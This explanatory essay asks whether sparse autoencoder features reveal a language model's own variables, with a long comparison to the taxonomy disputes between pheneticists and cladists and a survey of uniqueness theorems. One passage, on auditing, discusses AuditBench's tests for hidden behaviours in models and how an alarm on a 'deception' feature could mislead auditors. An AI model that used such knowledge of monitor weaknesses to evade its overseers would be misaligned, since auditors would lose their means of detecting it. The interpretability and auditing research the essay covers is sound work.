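# Do sparse feature dictionaries reveal a neural network's own categories or impose ours?

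## What a sparse dictionary is and what it would mean for its features to be the model's

A sparse dictionary is a large set of patterns for describing a neural network's internal activity, using only a few patterns at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, build these dictionaries because the raw activity is nearly unreadable. It consists of thousands of numbers that change with every word of input. Many of the patterns have obvious names, such as one in an early dictionary that switched on for Arabic script and another that switched on for DNA sequences. But a pattern can have an obvious name without the network itself using that category. Biologists once disputed a similar inference, which was whether clusters of similar organisms reflected real lines of descent.

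### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called the activation, for the token it is processing. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the entries. If the network moves the arrow along a particular direction whenever the text is French, the arrow's length along that direction shows whether the text is French. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks represent concepts this way. It holds for some concepts, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the strong version, which says it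 holds for all concepts, is false for some models.

An artificial neuron, whose output is a single entry in the list, usually doesn't carry a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

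The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three arrows of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one stored quantity. If only the first quantity is present, with value 1, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly, even though they are stored in only two dimensions. But if all three quantities are present in equal amounts, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when nothing is present, so no method of reading can tell the two situations apart. The scheme therefore works only when the quantities are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together.

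A neuron with mixed responses does not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two quantities lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both, even though the directions don't overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) turned the hypothesis into a procedure. If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, one can look for a set of directions that rebuilds every activation from a few of its members. The tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. With x for an activation, its standard form is:

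```
encoder:   z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
decoder:   x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec
loss:      average of  ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)
```

The encoder turns the activation into m numbers, one for each dictionary feature, and the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero to give z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the columns, weighted by z. The b terms are constant offsets. Training lowers a loss that combines the squared error of the rebuilt activation with a penalty on total feature activity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Practitioners often hold the columns at length one, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer.

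Take an activation with three entries, x = (3.4, 3.7, 12), and a dictionary of four features. One has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the label "French". Another has the direction (0, 0, 1) and the label "question". The remaining two point along (0, 0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0, 0). Let the encoder simply measure x along these directions, with no offsets. For "French" it gets 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5, and for "question" 12. The other two readings are negative, so they become zero. The decoder then computes

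```
5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 12 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 12)
```

which misses x by (0.4, −0.3, 0), a squared error of 0.25. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 17 = 1.7, and the loss on this example is 1.95.

A single feature labelled "French question" could replace the separate features. Its direction is (3, 4, 12) divided by its length, 13. The encoder gives this feature a value of 13, and the decoder returns the same (3, 4, 12) as before, with the same error. But the penalty falls to 1.3 and the loss to 1.55, so the dictionary with the combined feature scores better on this activation, even though nothing in the large network has changed.

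Stronger solvers for the same problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues chose this rather weak method partly because they worried that a stronger one might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should be about as powerful as one. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later work repeated it but left the empirical test open.

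### What the analyst chooses

Someone has to make at least six choices before training starts. The right-hand column shows the settings used in the main experiments of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). These settings are fairly typical of academic work.

| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Which activations the dictionary describes | Layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B |
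| Training text | Which inputs produce those activations | 500 million tokens of OpenWebText |
| Width | How many features the dictionary has | 73,728, or 32 per dimension |
| L0 | How many features are active on one token, on average | Five levels from 80 to 320 |
| Type of SAE | The rule that keeps most features off | ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK |
| Labelling | How features get their names and scores | Automated scoring plus inspection by hand |

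The types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU type uses the penalty above. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. In the Matryoshka type, smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

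Shi and colleagues are blunt that researchers choose a dictionary's width, meaning its number of features, and that it doesn't estimate how many things the model represents, though people easily read it that way. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. In 2024, a dictionary for GPT-4 reached 16 million features, and one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which roughly 12 million ever switched on.

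### The standard measures

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reconstructs. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A score of 1 means the dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the mean activation every time. The directions along which activations vary a lot dominate the score, even if they have little effect on the network's output.

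The auto-interpretation score tests the labels given to features. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, a language model was given examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activation on each of 540 unseen tokens, and the score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that a good score shows that the description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. It does not establish the feature's causal role. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) adds that a sound metric should separate what the network learned from artefacts of the data or the architecture.

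Similarity matching compares one dictionary with another, or with a list of known directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Korznikov and colleagues match each known direction to its nearest dictionary feature and report how many pairs exceed 0.8. Other researchers require one-to-one pairing, which is stricter. Directions in two separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so Bricken and colleagues compared features across networks by correlating their activity over about 41 million tokens. Their Arabic-script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in a second network.

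### Four ways to get a tidy feature

Suppose a dictionary contains a feature for French questions, with a clean set of examples and a high auto-interpretation score. The hoped-for explanation is that the SAE found this direction because the network had learned to represent French questions with it, and that some later layer uses that information to predict the next word.

The training text could produce the same feature even if the network did not use it. Activations are transformed inputs, and inputs are full of statistical structure that a network of finite size never learns to use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a network that computes some function of two numbers, x and y. In the training data the pairs lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as independent. Anyone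 who studies its activations will still find the curve and may think it important. Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that their own features were artefacts of correlations in the dataset carried into another space. Dictionaries do depend on the text used to train them, which Sharkey and colleagues list as an undesirable property in a method that people had hoped would find the fundamental units of computation.

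Training also builds in a sparsity prior, the assumption that few features are active at once. The arithmetic above showed how this can give a combined feature a lower penalty than its two parts. In the Apollo Research post's example, the inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and the network's later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two active on each input. It will instead learn the four combinations, because then only one is active on each input. The post argues that adjusting the penalty probably would not help. Sparsity is also not enough to reliably separate two quantities that always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no objective based on rebuilding activations can do so without further assumptions.

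The last source is the reader. A dictionary with many baffling features can still look impressive if people show only the ones they can name. Bricken and colleagues said that they picked their detailed case studies for ease of analysis, and they also rated a broader sample. The selection is now sometimes automatic. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in language models, the software ranks the features active at each token and keeps the strongest 50. A language model then removes those it classifies as low-level or syntactic, along with positions where the active features do not form a coherent group. This is a sensible way to save an investigator's time, but the remaining features look meaningful partly because the filtering removed the ones that did not. Joshi and colleagues draw a comparison with topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents,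 where labels could impose meaning on arbitrary clusters.

A single feature can have all four causes. "French" may be a quantity the network uses, a strong regularity of the text, a pattern the dictionary can encode compactly and a concept that is easy to name, so a neat list of examples is weak evidence for any one of them. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to remove one and check whether the feature still appears.

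### What "the model's own" could mean

Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not choose between the two views, but thought that finding similar features in different networks supported the first. The question is difficult partly because calling a feature "the model's own" can be a weak claim or a much stronger one.

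Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure can predict a quantity better with the activation than without it. A stronger version specifies the kind of procedure and its accuracy. The third claim is that the dictionary has found the actual directions from which the activations are built. The fourth is that the network behaves the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original, and the fifth is that changing a feature changes behaviour through the route the researcher proposed. The strongest is that an account based on features predicts the results of changes that weren't used to fit it. A stronger claim doesn't necessarily imply the weaker ones, and a quantity can be readable from the activation even when the directions behind it remain undetermined.

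The presence of a property in a network's activations is not enough to settle the dispute, because a simple linear readout can recover many properties of the input even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Settling it requires a model variable, which is a quantity that the network's later computation uses.

An example in the Apollo Research post shows the difference exactly. A layer takes in a number x, passes it through ten neurons, and adds up their outputs with fixed weights to approximate x². The activation is a list of ten numbers, all functions of x. The output weights pick out a single direction in that ten-dimensional space. The nine directions perpendicular to it carry plenty of information about x, but they have no effect on the result. In this layer the approximation to x² is a model variable, and two activations with the same value for it produce the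 same output however much they differ in the other directions. An SAE is trained on the ten numbers without the output weights, so nothing in its training singles out the direction that affects the output.

The same layer shows why changing the output by pushing on a feature is not enough to establish that the feature is the model's. A direction at 60 degrees to the correct one moves the output half as far, and most directions will move it somewhat. Joshi and colleagues accordingly treat successful steering, or changing behaviour by adding a direction to the activation, as evidence that the direction is a control handle. Calling it a variable of the model requires further evidence, for instance that it works across different kinds of text and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. A theorem that only one sparse dictionary fits the activations is not enough either, unless the result is also connected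 to what later layers read.

This question matters to people who audit models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses dictionary features as the variables of an audit and tests them with interventions, and the investigating agent in *AuditBench* receives features with explanations. If a feature labelled "deception" is one of the model's variables, an alarm on it responds to something the model is about to act on, but if the feature reflects the text, the alarm may go off because the conversation is about deception. The absence of an alarm can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format did, so an auditor using the wrong dictionary could have concluded that the model had no such concept.

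## How biologists disputed whether clustering by similarity finds lineages

An auditor who trusts a dictionary feature assumes that a method for finding patterns in measurements has found something that exists independently of the method. Taxonomists, the biologists who classify organisms, argued over a similar assumption from the 1960s to the 1980s. They measured bones, wings and bacterial cultures, and many of them hoped to find lineages, or lines of descent.

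Biologists were split into three camps. Evolutionary taxonomists, the established school, grouped organisms by descent and by how much each group had changed since it branched off. Pheneticists grouped them by overall similarity across many characters, which are traits that biologists can compare between organisms. Cladists used branching descent alone. The dispute was so bitter that historians call it the Systematics Wars. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of the pheneticist Robert Sokal (2024) mentions angry opponents at his debates and a museum curator who planned to delay his retirement to disprove a forecast about computers in museums.

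### The established method

For about a century after Darwin, specialists worked out ancestry mainly by judgement, using decades of experience with a group such as beetles to decide which traits were good evidence of descent and which evolutionary stories were plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) notes that this worked well where the evidence was clear, and that by the late 1800s systematists broadly agreed on the branching order of many vertebrate groups. The pheneticists complained that in hard cases the winning hypothesis was often the one supported by the more eminent biologist.

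George Gaylord Simpson, who led the established school with Ernst Mayr, tried to write down its method in 1961. He listed eight steps, from selecting specimens, through comparing them and inferring an evolutionary pattern, to naming the groups. He added that taxonomists go through the steps with a good deal of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, argues that almost all of the expert's practical knowledge lay in that backtracking, the part an outsider could not follow.

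Mayr's treatment of birds and crocodiles shows how much could depend on judgement. Crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards. Mayr still put crocodiles with lizards among the reptiles, and gave birds a separate group of equal rank, because birds had acquired many new adaptations. It is reasonable to want a classification to reflect such changes, but nobody can infer the order of branching from this one, and it contains no rule for how much change justifies a separate rank.

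### The pheneticists' case

Three groups of researchers independently published the founding papers of phenetics between June 1957 and July 1958. Most of them were outsiders who needed classifications and did not trust the existing ones. Geoffrey Harrison, a biological anthropologist, was puzzling over fossil skulls from Mount Carmel. He and the zoologist Arthur Cain looked for a defensible way to choose characters. Peter Sneath, a medical bacteriologist, had sorted 38 strains of *Chromobacterium* into two groups and wanted to know whether they were two species.

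Sokal, an entomologist trained in statistics, got into the subject through a bet. He told his colleagues at lunch that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than they could by traditional means. Charles Michener, the department's authority on bees, gave him data on 122 characters in 98 species. According to Sterner, the calculation slightly improved on Michener's own classification, and Michener accepted the result and became a co-author. They took a couple of years to notice that the method had used no information about evolution.

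Perhaps the pheneticists' best argument was that if a calculation from similarities alone could match an expert's supposedly evolutionary classification, the expert may have been judging similarity all along and adding the ancestry afterwards. Sokal and Michener both drew this conclusion, but they later disagreed about whether to bring evolutionary considerations back in.

Sokal and Sneath set out the general method in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). The taxonomist selects specimens, measures their characters, codes the measurements in a table, calculates the similarity of every pair, and clusters the specimens by similarity. Each stage uses only the output of the one before. A taxonomist who dislikes the result can start again with other specimens, characters or algorithms, but cannot adjust an intermediate step to get a more plausible group. Two people who use the same table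 and settings will get the same tree.

Sokal and Sneath gave every character equal weight. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the reason came to him on a London bus: some attributes look more important than others only because they are correlated with many others. Feathers, for example, seem important because an animal with feathers also has a beak, wings and hollow bones. If all of these are in the table at equal weight, the birds will group together without anyone having to declare that feathers matter. Sokal and Sneath also treated the measured characters as a sample from a much larger population of traits, ultimately contained in the genome, and expected the classification to stabilize as the sample grew.

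The pheneticists also had good reason to distrust claims about ancestry. Many groups, especially bacteria, have few useful fossils, so taxonomists could infer their ancestry only from resemblances between living forms. A taxonomist who then used that ancestry to decide which resemblances counted seemed to be reasoning in a circle. The pheneticists proposed to classify organisms first and speculate about their history later.

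Many pheneticists never claimed that their clusters were lineages. Sneath and Sokal wrote in *Numerical Taxonomy* (1973) that phenetic similarity may be a sign of shared descent but need not agree with it. They called the things they clustered "operational taxonomic units", partly to avoid the evolutionary overtones of "species". Sokal published the first parsimony algorithm for inferring ancestry, with Joseph Camin in 1965, but he regarded this as a separate job from classification. So pointing out that some clusters are not lineages does not refute phenetics. The practical danger was that people would read the clusters as lineages. Pheneticists and cladists both drew their results as branching trees, and Willi Hennig, the founder of cladistics, warned in the 1960s that using one kind of diagram for different kinds of knowledge would cause confusion.

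### Clustering four species by average distance

The pheneticists' best-known algorithm, average-linkage clustering or UPGMA (unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean), is simple enough to run by hand. Gary Schnell used it in 1970 to group gulls by 51 measurements of their skeletons.

Take four species. A and B are each other's closest relatives, and C branched off before A and B separated. O is an outgroup, a species that biologists have independent reasons to place outside the other three. The distances between them, which one can think of as numbers of differences, are these:

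| | A | B | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| O | 7 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

The algorithm joins the closest pair into a single cluster, recalculates the distance from that cluster to everything else as the average of its members' distances, and repeats.

```
smallest distance:  A–C = 4                       join A and C

new distances:      AC–B = (7 + 9) / 2 = 8
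                    AC–O = (7 + 7) / 2 = 7
                    B–O  = 12                     join AC and O

last distance:      ACO–B = (7 + 9 + 12) / 3 ≈ 9.3    join B
```

The result pairs A with C, then adds the outgroup before B. This is a fair summary of resemblance, since A and C differ least and B differs most, but it is badly wrong as a family tree.

The true tree, with the amount of change on each branch, looks like this:

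```
O ──5──●──1──●──1── A
       │     │
       2     6
       │     │
       C     B
```

The distance between two species in the table is the sum of the numbers along the path between them. The distance from A to C, for example, is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. B has changed six times as much as A since the two separated, so it now looks unlike all the other species, including A, its closest relative.

Average linkage places all the members of a cluster at the same depth below the point where they join. This reflects their descent correctly only if every lineage changes at the same rate. If B had changed as slowly as A, its distances would have been 2 to A, 4 to C and 7 to O, and the algorithm would have correctly joined A with B, then added C, then O.

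### Recovering the true tree from the same distances

The four-point test also uses nothing but the six distances. There are three ways to split four species into two pairs, and for each one the test adds the distances within the pairs:

```
AB + CO = 7 + 7  = 14
AC + BO = 4 + 12 = 16
AO + BC = 7 + 9  = 16
```

The smallest sum gives the correct pairing because the path from A to B and the path from C to O both avoid the middle branch in the diagram. With either of the other pairings, both paths cross that branch, so the total includes its length twice, which adds the extra 2. Each sum includes B's long branch exactly once, so that branch does not affect the comparison. The test therefore separates A and B from C and O. Since O is the outgroup, A and B must be the closest relatives among the other three.

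So the table did contain the information, and the clustering went wrong because of the assumption of equal rates. If rates were equal, A, B and C would all be the same distance from O, but the distances in the table are 7, 12 and 7.

Measuring more characters would not have corrected the clustering. With a thousand times as many characters changing at the same relative rates, every distance would grow a thousandfold and A would still join C. Sokal and Sneath expected a classification to stabilize as more characters were added, and this one could do so while still giving the wrong family tree.

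The four-point test has its own assumption, that changes add up along the branches. If the same character changes twice, or two species independently change in the same way, the distances are too small. Real distances rarely fit a tree exactly, so Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Anthony Edwards proposed in 1967 to find the best-fitting branch lengths for each possible tree and choose the tree with the smallest squared error.

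The sparsity prior of a sparse autoencoder can cause a similar problem. Training on more French questions would produce the combined "French question" feature more reliably, but that would not show whether the network treats "French" and "question" separately.

### Convergence, homology and shared derived characters

Similarity can mislead not only when lines evolve at unequal rates but also when they converge, independently evolving the same trait, usually because they face similar conditions. Biologists call a resemblance homologous if the organisms inherited it from a common ancestor. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, which both animals inherited from an early four-limbed ancestor, but not as wings, because each line evolved flight separately. Grouping birds and bats as "flying four-limbed animals" would be useful for studying aerodynamics, but the group would not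 correspond to a lineage.

Hennig recognized, in a German book of 1950 and an English one of 1966, that even homologous resemblance is often no evidence for a group. Lizards, turkeys, platypuses and mice all develop inside an amniotic sac. The sac is good evidence that they form a group that excludes frogs, which lack one, but it is no evidence that platypuses are closer to mice than to lizards, because all four inherited it from a more distant ancestor. Mammary glands are evidence for that closer relationship, since they first appeared on the branch leading to mammals. Cladists therefore count only shared derived characters, meaning new traits that two or more species inherited from the ancestor in which the trait arose.

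Velasco (2013), in *Philosophy and Phylogenetics*, gives a worked example of how far this can depart from overall similarity. In his example, three species, here called P, Q and R, share a common ancestor that had none of twenty traits.

| Characters | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | present | absent | absent |
| 16 to 19 | present | present | absent |
| 20 | absent | present | present |

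Q and R match on 16 of the 20 characters, while P and Q match on 4, so clustering by similarity would put Q with R. But in 15 of the matches between Q and R, both species lack a trait because neither has changed from the ancestor. Only P acquired these traits, so each requires one change wherever P sits on the tree.

The cladists usually chose among trees by parsimony, which selects the tree that requires the fewest changes. If P and Q are closest relatives, characters 16 to 19 need only one change each, on the branch leading to both. Character 20 needs two, because either Q and R acquired it independently or it arose once and P lost it. The total is 15 + 4 + 2 = 21 changes. Pairing Q with R needs 24 and pairing P with R needs 25, so parsimony selects the tree that joins P and Q, even though they match on only four characters.

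All of this depends on knowing which state of a trait is ancestral. Outgroups help, because a trait that also occurs in a more distant relative is probably old. But biologists use shared traits to infer the tree and then use the tree to decide which traits are homologous. Hennig called this reciprocal illumination, and Sokal and Sneath called it circular. In 1967 the philosopher David Hull replied to the same charge against evolutionary taxonomy. His abstract on PhilArchive describes the method as successive approximation, which only looks circular. A biologist makes a provisional tree, finds that a character fits it badly, re-examines the character and revises one or the other. That reply is sound as long as the evidence can overturn the starting guess, which it can't if the biologist explains away every character that doesn't fit.

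Parsimony at least made the cladists' rule explicit enough for a computer to apply. James Farris and his colleagues published numerical methods based on Hennig's theory in 1970, and Farris later defended parsimony as a general principle of scientific explanation because it minimizes unexplained coincidences. Velasco objects that counting every change equally is itself a weighting scheme and needs as much justification as any other. An animal's number of limbs is a much better guide to its ancestry than its number of teeth, which is a better guide than its number of hairs. Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that parsimony can also converge on a false tree when rates of evolution are very unequal, so cladists still faced the problem in the four-species example.

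### Hull's critique of classification without theory

In 1970 Hull compared the three schools in a long review, *Contemporary Systematic Philosophies*. He concentrated on the pheneticists' hope of building a classification without theory and interpreting it theoretically afterwards, which he thought was an illusion. He argued that observing traits depends on theory from the start, and that scientists have to develop their classifications and theories together because letting either get far ahead of the other does harm.

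Pheneticists, who group organisms by overall similarity, rely on knowledge of biology before they calculate anything. A caterpillar and the butterfly it turns into differ in almost every visible character, so a similarity calculation would put them far apart. No pheneticist would enter them as separate kinds of animal, because everyone knows that one grows into the other. Identifying homologous parts also requires this kind of knowledge. To compare the forelimb lengths of a bat, a whale and a lizard, someone has to decide that a wing, a flipper and a leg are versions of the same thing.

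The pheneticists had a partial answer. Sneath and Sokal discussed homology in detail in their second book, and Sneath later admitted that they had glossed over it in the first. They could also say that critics had exaggerated what they were ruling out. They wanted to exclude conjecture about the ancestry of the group under study, at least on the first pass, but not all biological knowledge. For example, a taxonomist can know that caterpillars become butterflies without having any opinion about which butterflies are related. The pheneticists also relied openly on the idea that characters reflect the genome.

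This defends the procedure as repeatable but not as neutral. Suppose that a single evolutionary change lengthens the skull, and the table contains ten measurements of the skull. Under equal weighting, the change counts ten times. The pheneticists' rules excluded logically redundant characters, such as a radius and a diameter, but skull measurements are connected only biologically, and one needs a theory of how skulls grow to know how many independent facts they represent. A pheneticist who declines to use such a theory still counts the change ten times.

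The same applies to a dictionary learned without labels. An SAE has no list of concepts to look for, and two researchers who use the same settings will apply the same rule, which is an advantage over picking neurons by eye. But the method can be repeatable even if the squared error and the sparsity penalty don't divide up the activations the way the network does.

### How the dispute ended

The cladists largely won the dispute over what a classification should record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that biologists who name a group above the species level now almost always mean a complete branch, which is an ancestor with all of its descendants. Birds count as dinosaurs under this rule. The traditional group of fishes doesn't qualify, because it excludes frogs even though lungfish are more closely related to frogs than to pufferfish. The rule prevailed because complete branches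 are useful in explanations. For example, a biologist who wants to know whether new pollinators drove the diversity of a group of flowers has to know which species share a history.

Felsenstein gives a less flattering account of how the quarrel faded. He calls himself a member of the "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much school", and argues that biologists began to use evolutionary trees directly and stopped caring much about the names of groups. Many of the people who built those trees were biochemists and geneticists from outside the dispute, who worked with protein sequences and, later, DNA. In 1967, Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash built a tree from a single protein. It placed turtles closer to birds than to snakes, which they listed as an anomaly. Later studies, including some of whole genomes, have mostly supported that placement.

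Molecular work also gave support to clustering by similarity. In 1977 Carl Woese and George Fox reported that some microbes classed as bacteria were as distant from the other bacteria as plants and animals are. Their evidence was a table of similarity scores between fragments of ribosomal RNA. Biologists had missed this lineage, now called the archaea, while they looked mostly at the form and habits of the cells. So a method based on similarity can find a real lineage if the characters are suitable. The pheneticists were right that treating large amounts of data uniformly could reveal what experts missed by relying on their favourite traits.

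Molecular phylogenetics textbooks still include average-linkage clustering. The algorithm has not changed, but the books now present it as a way to infer descent when rates of genetic change are roughly constant, a condition that failed for species B.

The more common approach today puts such assumptions into a statistical model. A biologist writes down the probability that one DNA base changes into another along a branch, and then calculates

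```
likelihood of a tree = P(data | tree, θ)
```

where θ stands for the rates of change, the branch lengths and any other adjustable quantities. The preferred tree is the one that, with its best values of θ, makes the observed sequences most probable. For the four species above, one could fit a model with a single rate for all branches and another with a separate rate for each, and compare how well they fit. Velasco considers this the main advantage of model-based methods over parsimony, since biologists can test and change the assumptions. The models are still imperfect, and he says plainly that nobody knows how much harm that does.

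Phenetics also changed how biologists work. Biologists of every school adopted the table of coded characters, and with it a division between people who study methods of analysis and people who know the organisms. Sterner argues that this division outlasted most of the original programme and has not been entirely good for the field. In microbiology, Sneath's methods became the basis of computer identification of bacteria, which aims to name a culture correctly and needs no theory of its descent. A cluster that predicts a strain's other properties is useful for that purpose whether or not it is a lineage.

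The pattern cladists, a branch of the winning side, kept the pheneticists' caution. They hold that a tree only summarizes how characters are distributed, and that reading history into it requires a further argument. Their position resembles the view that dictionary features are a convenient description of activations, and that any claim about the network's computation requires a further argument too.

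### Where the parallel with dictionaries is weak

Pheneticists and cladists both agreed that there had been a history. The lineage of species A, for example, either separated from B's after it separated from C's or did not. Velasco explains that the history is not quite this simple. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, species interbreed, and the tree for one gene can differ from the tree for the species that carry it. Some biologists doubt that there is a single Tree of Life. But these complications are also events that either happened or did not, and a network with rejoining branches can represent them.

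A neural network may not contain any such fact for a dictionary to recover. Suppose a layer computes two quantities, p and q, and everything later in the network depends only on p² + q². The quantities (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 would describe the layer equally well, because their squares add up to the same total. If p = 3 and q = 4, the total is 25 for both pairs. No experiment on the later computation could show that p and q are the real pair. Most layers are less symmetrical, and some descriptions will be clearly better than others, but nothing guarantees that exactly one is correct.

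Biologists also had a theory of how their data arose. Descent with modification predicts that traits will fall into groups within groups, and the four-point test works because distances along a tree follow a specific arithmetic rule. The nearest equivalent for dictionaries is the hypothesis that activations are sums of a few directions out of many. This hypothesis constrains the data much less, and it is part of what the dictionaries are supposed to test.

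Classifications also differ from dictionaries in form. An organism belongs to only one group at any level of a classification, while an activation can have dozens of active features at once, each accounting for part of it. Clustering errors put species in the wrong groups, but a mistaken dictionary might merge two quantities into one feature, split one quantity among several, or spread it thinly over features labelled as something else. Tests from taxonomy therefore need some adaptation before researchers can apply them to dictionaries.

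The biologists in the Systematics Wars had to infer a process from its results, because nobody can go back and alter an ancestor of the birds to see which living species change. A researcher studying a neural network can experiment on the process itself by changing an activation along a proposed direction, running the remaining layers and measuring how the output changes. The researcher can repeat this as often as necessary, with everything else held fixed.

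## The view that dictionaries recover the model's own features

Researchers who think that dictionaries recover a network's own features rely on the linear representation hypothesis, much as biologists relied on descent with modification to test their trees. Each theory predicts a particular pattern in the data. If a network builds its activations by adding up a few directions from a fixed set, then under certain conditions only one set fits the activations, so anyone who finds a sparse dictionary that fits has found the network's own directions. Researchers who studied images and the brain proved the first theorems of this kind, and in 2026 several groups extended them to language models.

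### Activations as sparse sums

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as an equation. If f(x) is the activation that a network produces for an input x, then

```
f(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_M(x)·a_M = A z(x)
```

Each a is a fixed direction of length one and forms a column of the matrix A. Each z is the strength of one feature on the input, and is zero or positive. The number of features, M, can be far larger than the number of dimensions, but at most K are active on any one input. Peng and colleagues call these hypothetical features atoms and their account the atomic theory. For a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, the atoms might include tennis, each of the two players, England and a one-sided win.

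A network that stores features this way also has to read them back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat storage and reading as separate parts of the hypothesis. They prove that even if the next layer reads every feature with a simple weighted sum, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The main limit is how many features are active at once, and Shi and colleagues note that the width needed for such a readout grows nearly with the square of that number. So a layer with a few thousand dimensions could store a very large number of features, as long as each input activates few of them.

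### Why sparsity can leave only one dictionary

Without a limit on the number of active features, countless dictionaries would satisfy the equation. For example, replacing "French" and "question" with their sum and difference would rebuild every activation just as well. Sparsity favors the original pair, because a French statement uses only one of the original features but needs both replacements.

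Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a theorem. In the easiest case, each input has one active feature, so every activation lies on one of M lines through the origin. Any other dictionary that uses one of its M features per input must also have a feature for each line. If two features are active, the activations for French questions fill one plane and those for French computer code fill another. These planes meet only along the "French" direction, so finding the planes is enough to find the features. The general proof repeats this step with larger combinations.

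The theorem requires that no two different sparse combinations produce the same activation (the spark condition) and that the data contain enough examples of each combination. Then every dictionary of the same size and sparsity that rebuilds the data is the original one, apart from the order and scaling of its features, whichever algorithm found it. If activations met these conditions, much of the worry about artefacts of the method would go away.

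But "enough examples" can mean an enormous number. One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random examples of each combination of k features. With 100 features and 3 active, there are 161,700 combinations, so 646,800 examples suffice. With 4,096 features and 40 active, a realistic size for a small SAE, the figure is about 10⁹⁸. Hillar and Sommer add that smaller samples worked in computer experiments.

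Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that the data need not contain every combination of features. It can be enough that each feature is the only one shared by all the combinations it appears in. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, and each row and each column is a combination of ten, then each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column. These 20 combinations can therefore be enough, out of 17 trillion possible combinations of ten, although each still has to occur very many times at different strengths. The theorem also allows for a little noise and a dictionary that is somewhat too large. In the grid example, a dictionary of 110 features must still contain at least 90 of the original 100.

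### The uniqueness theorem of the atomic theory

Someone who trains an SAE knows neither M nor K. Peng and colleagues therefore asked whether a rival dictionary of a different size or sparsity could do as well. Suppose that the atoms rebuild every activation exactly, and that they occur in rich enough combinations. Take any other exact dictionary, with M′ features and at most K′ active at once. Their Theorem 1 states that

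```
K′ ≥ K
if K′ = K and M′ = M, the rival is the atomic dictionary in another order
if M′ < M, then K′ ≥ 2K
```

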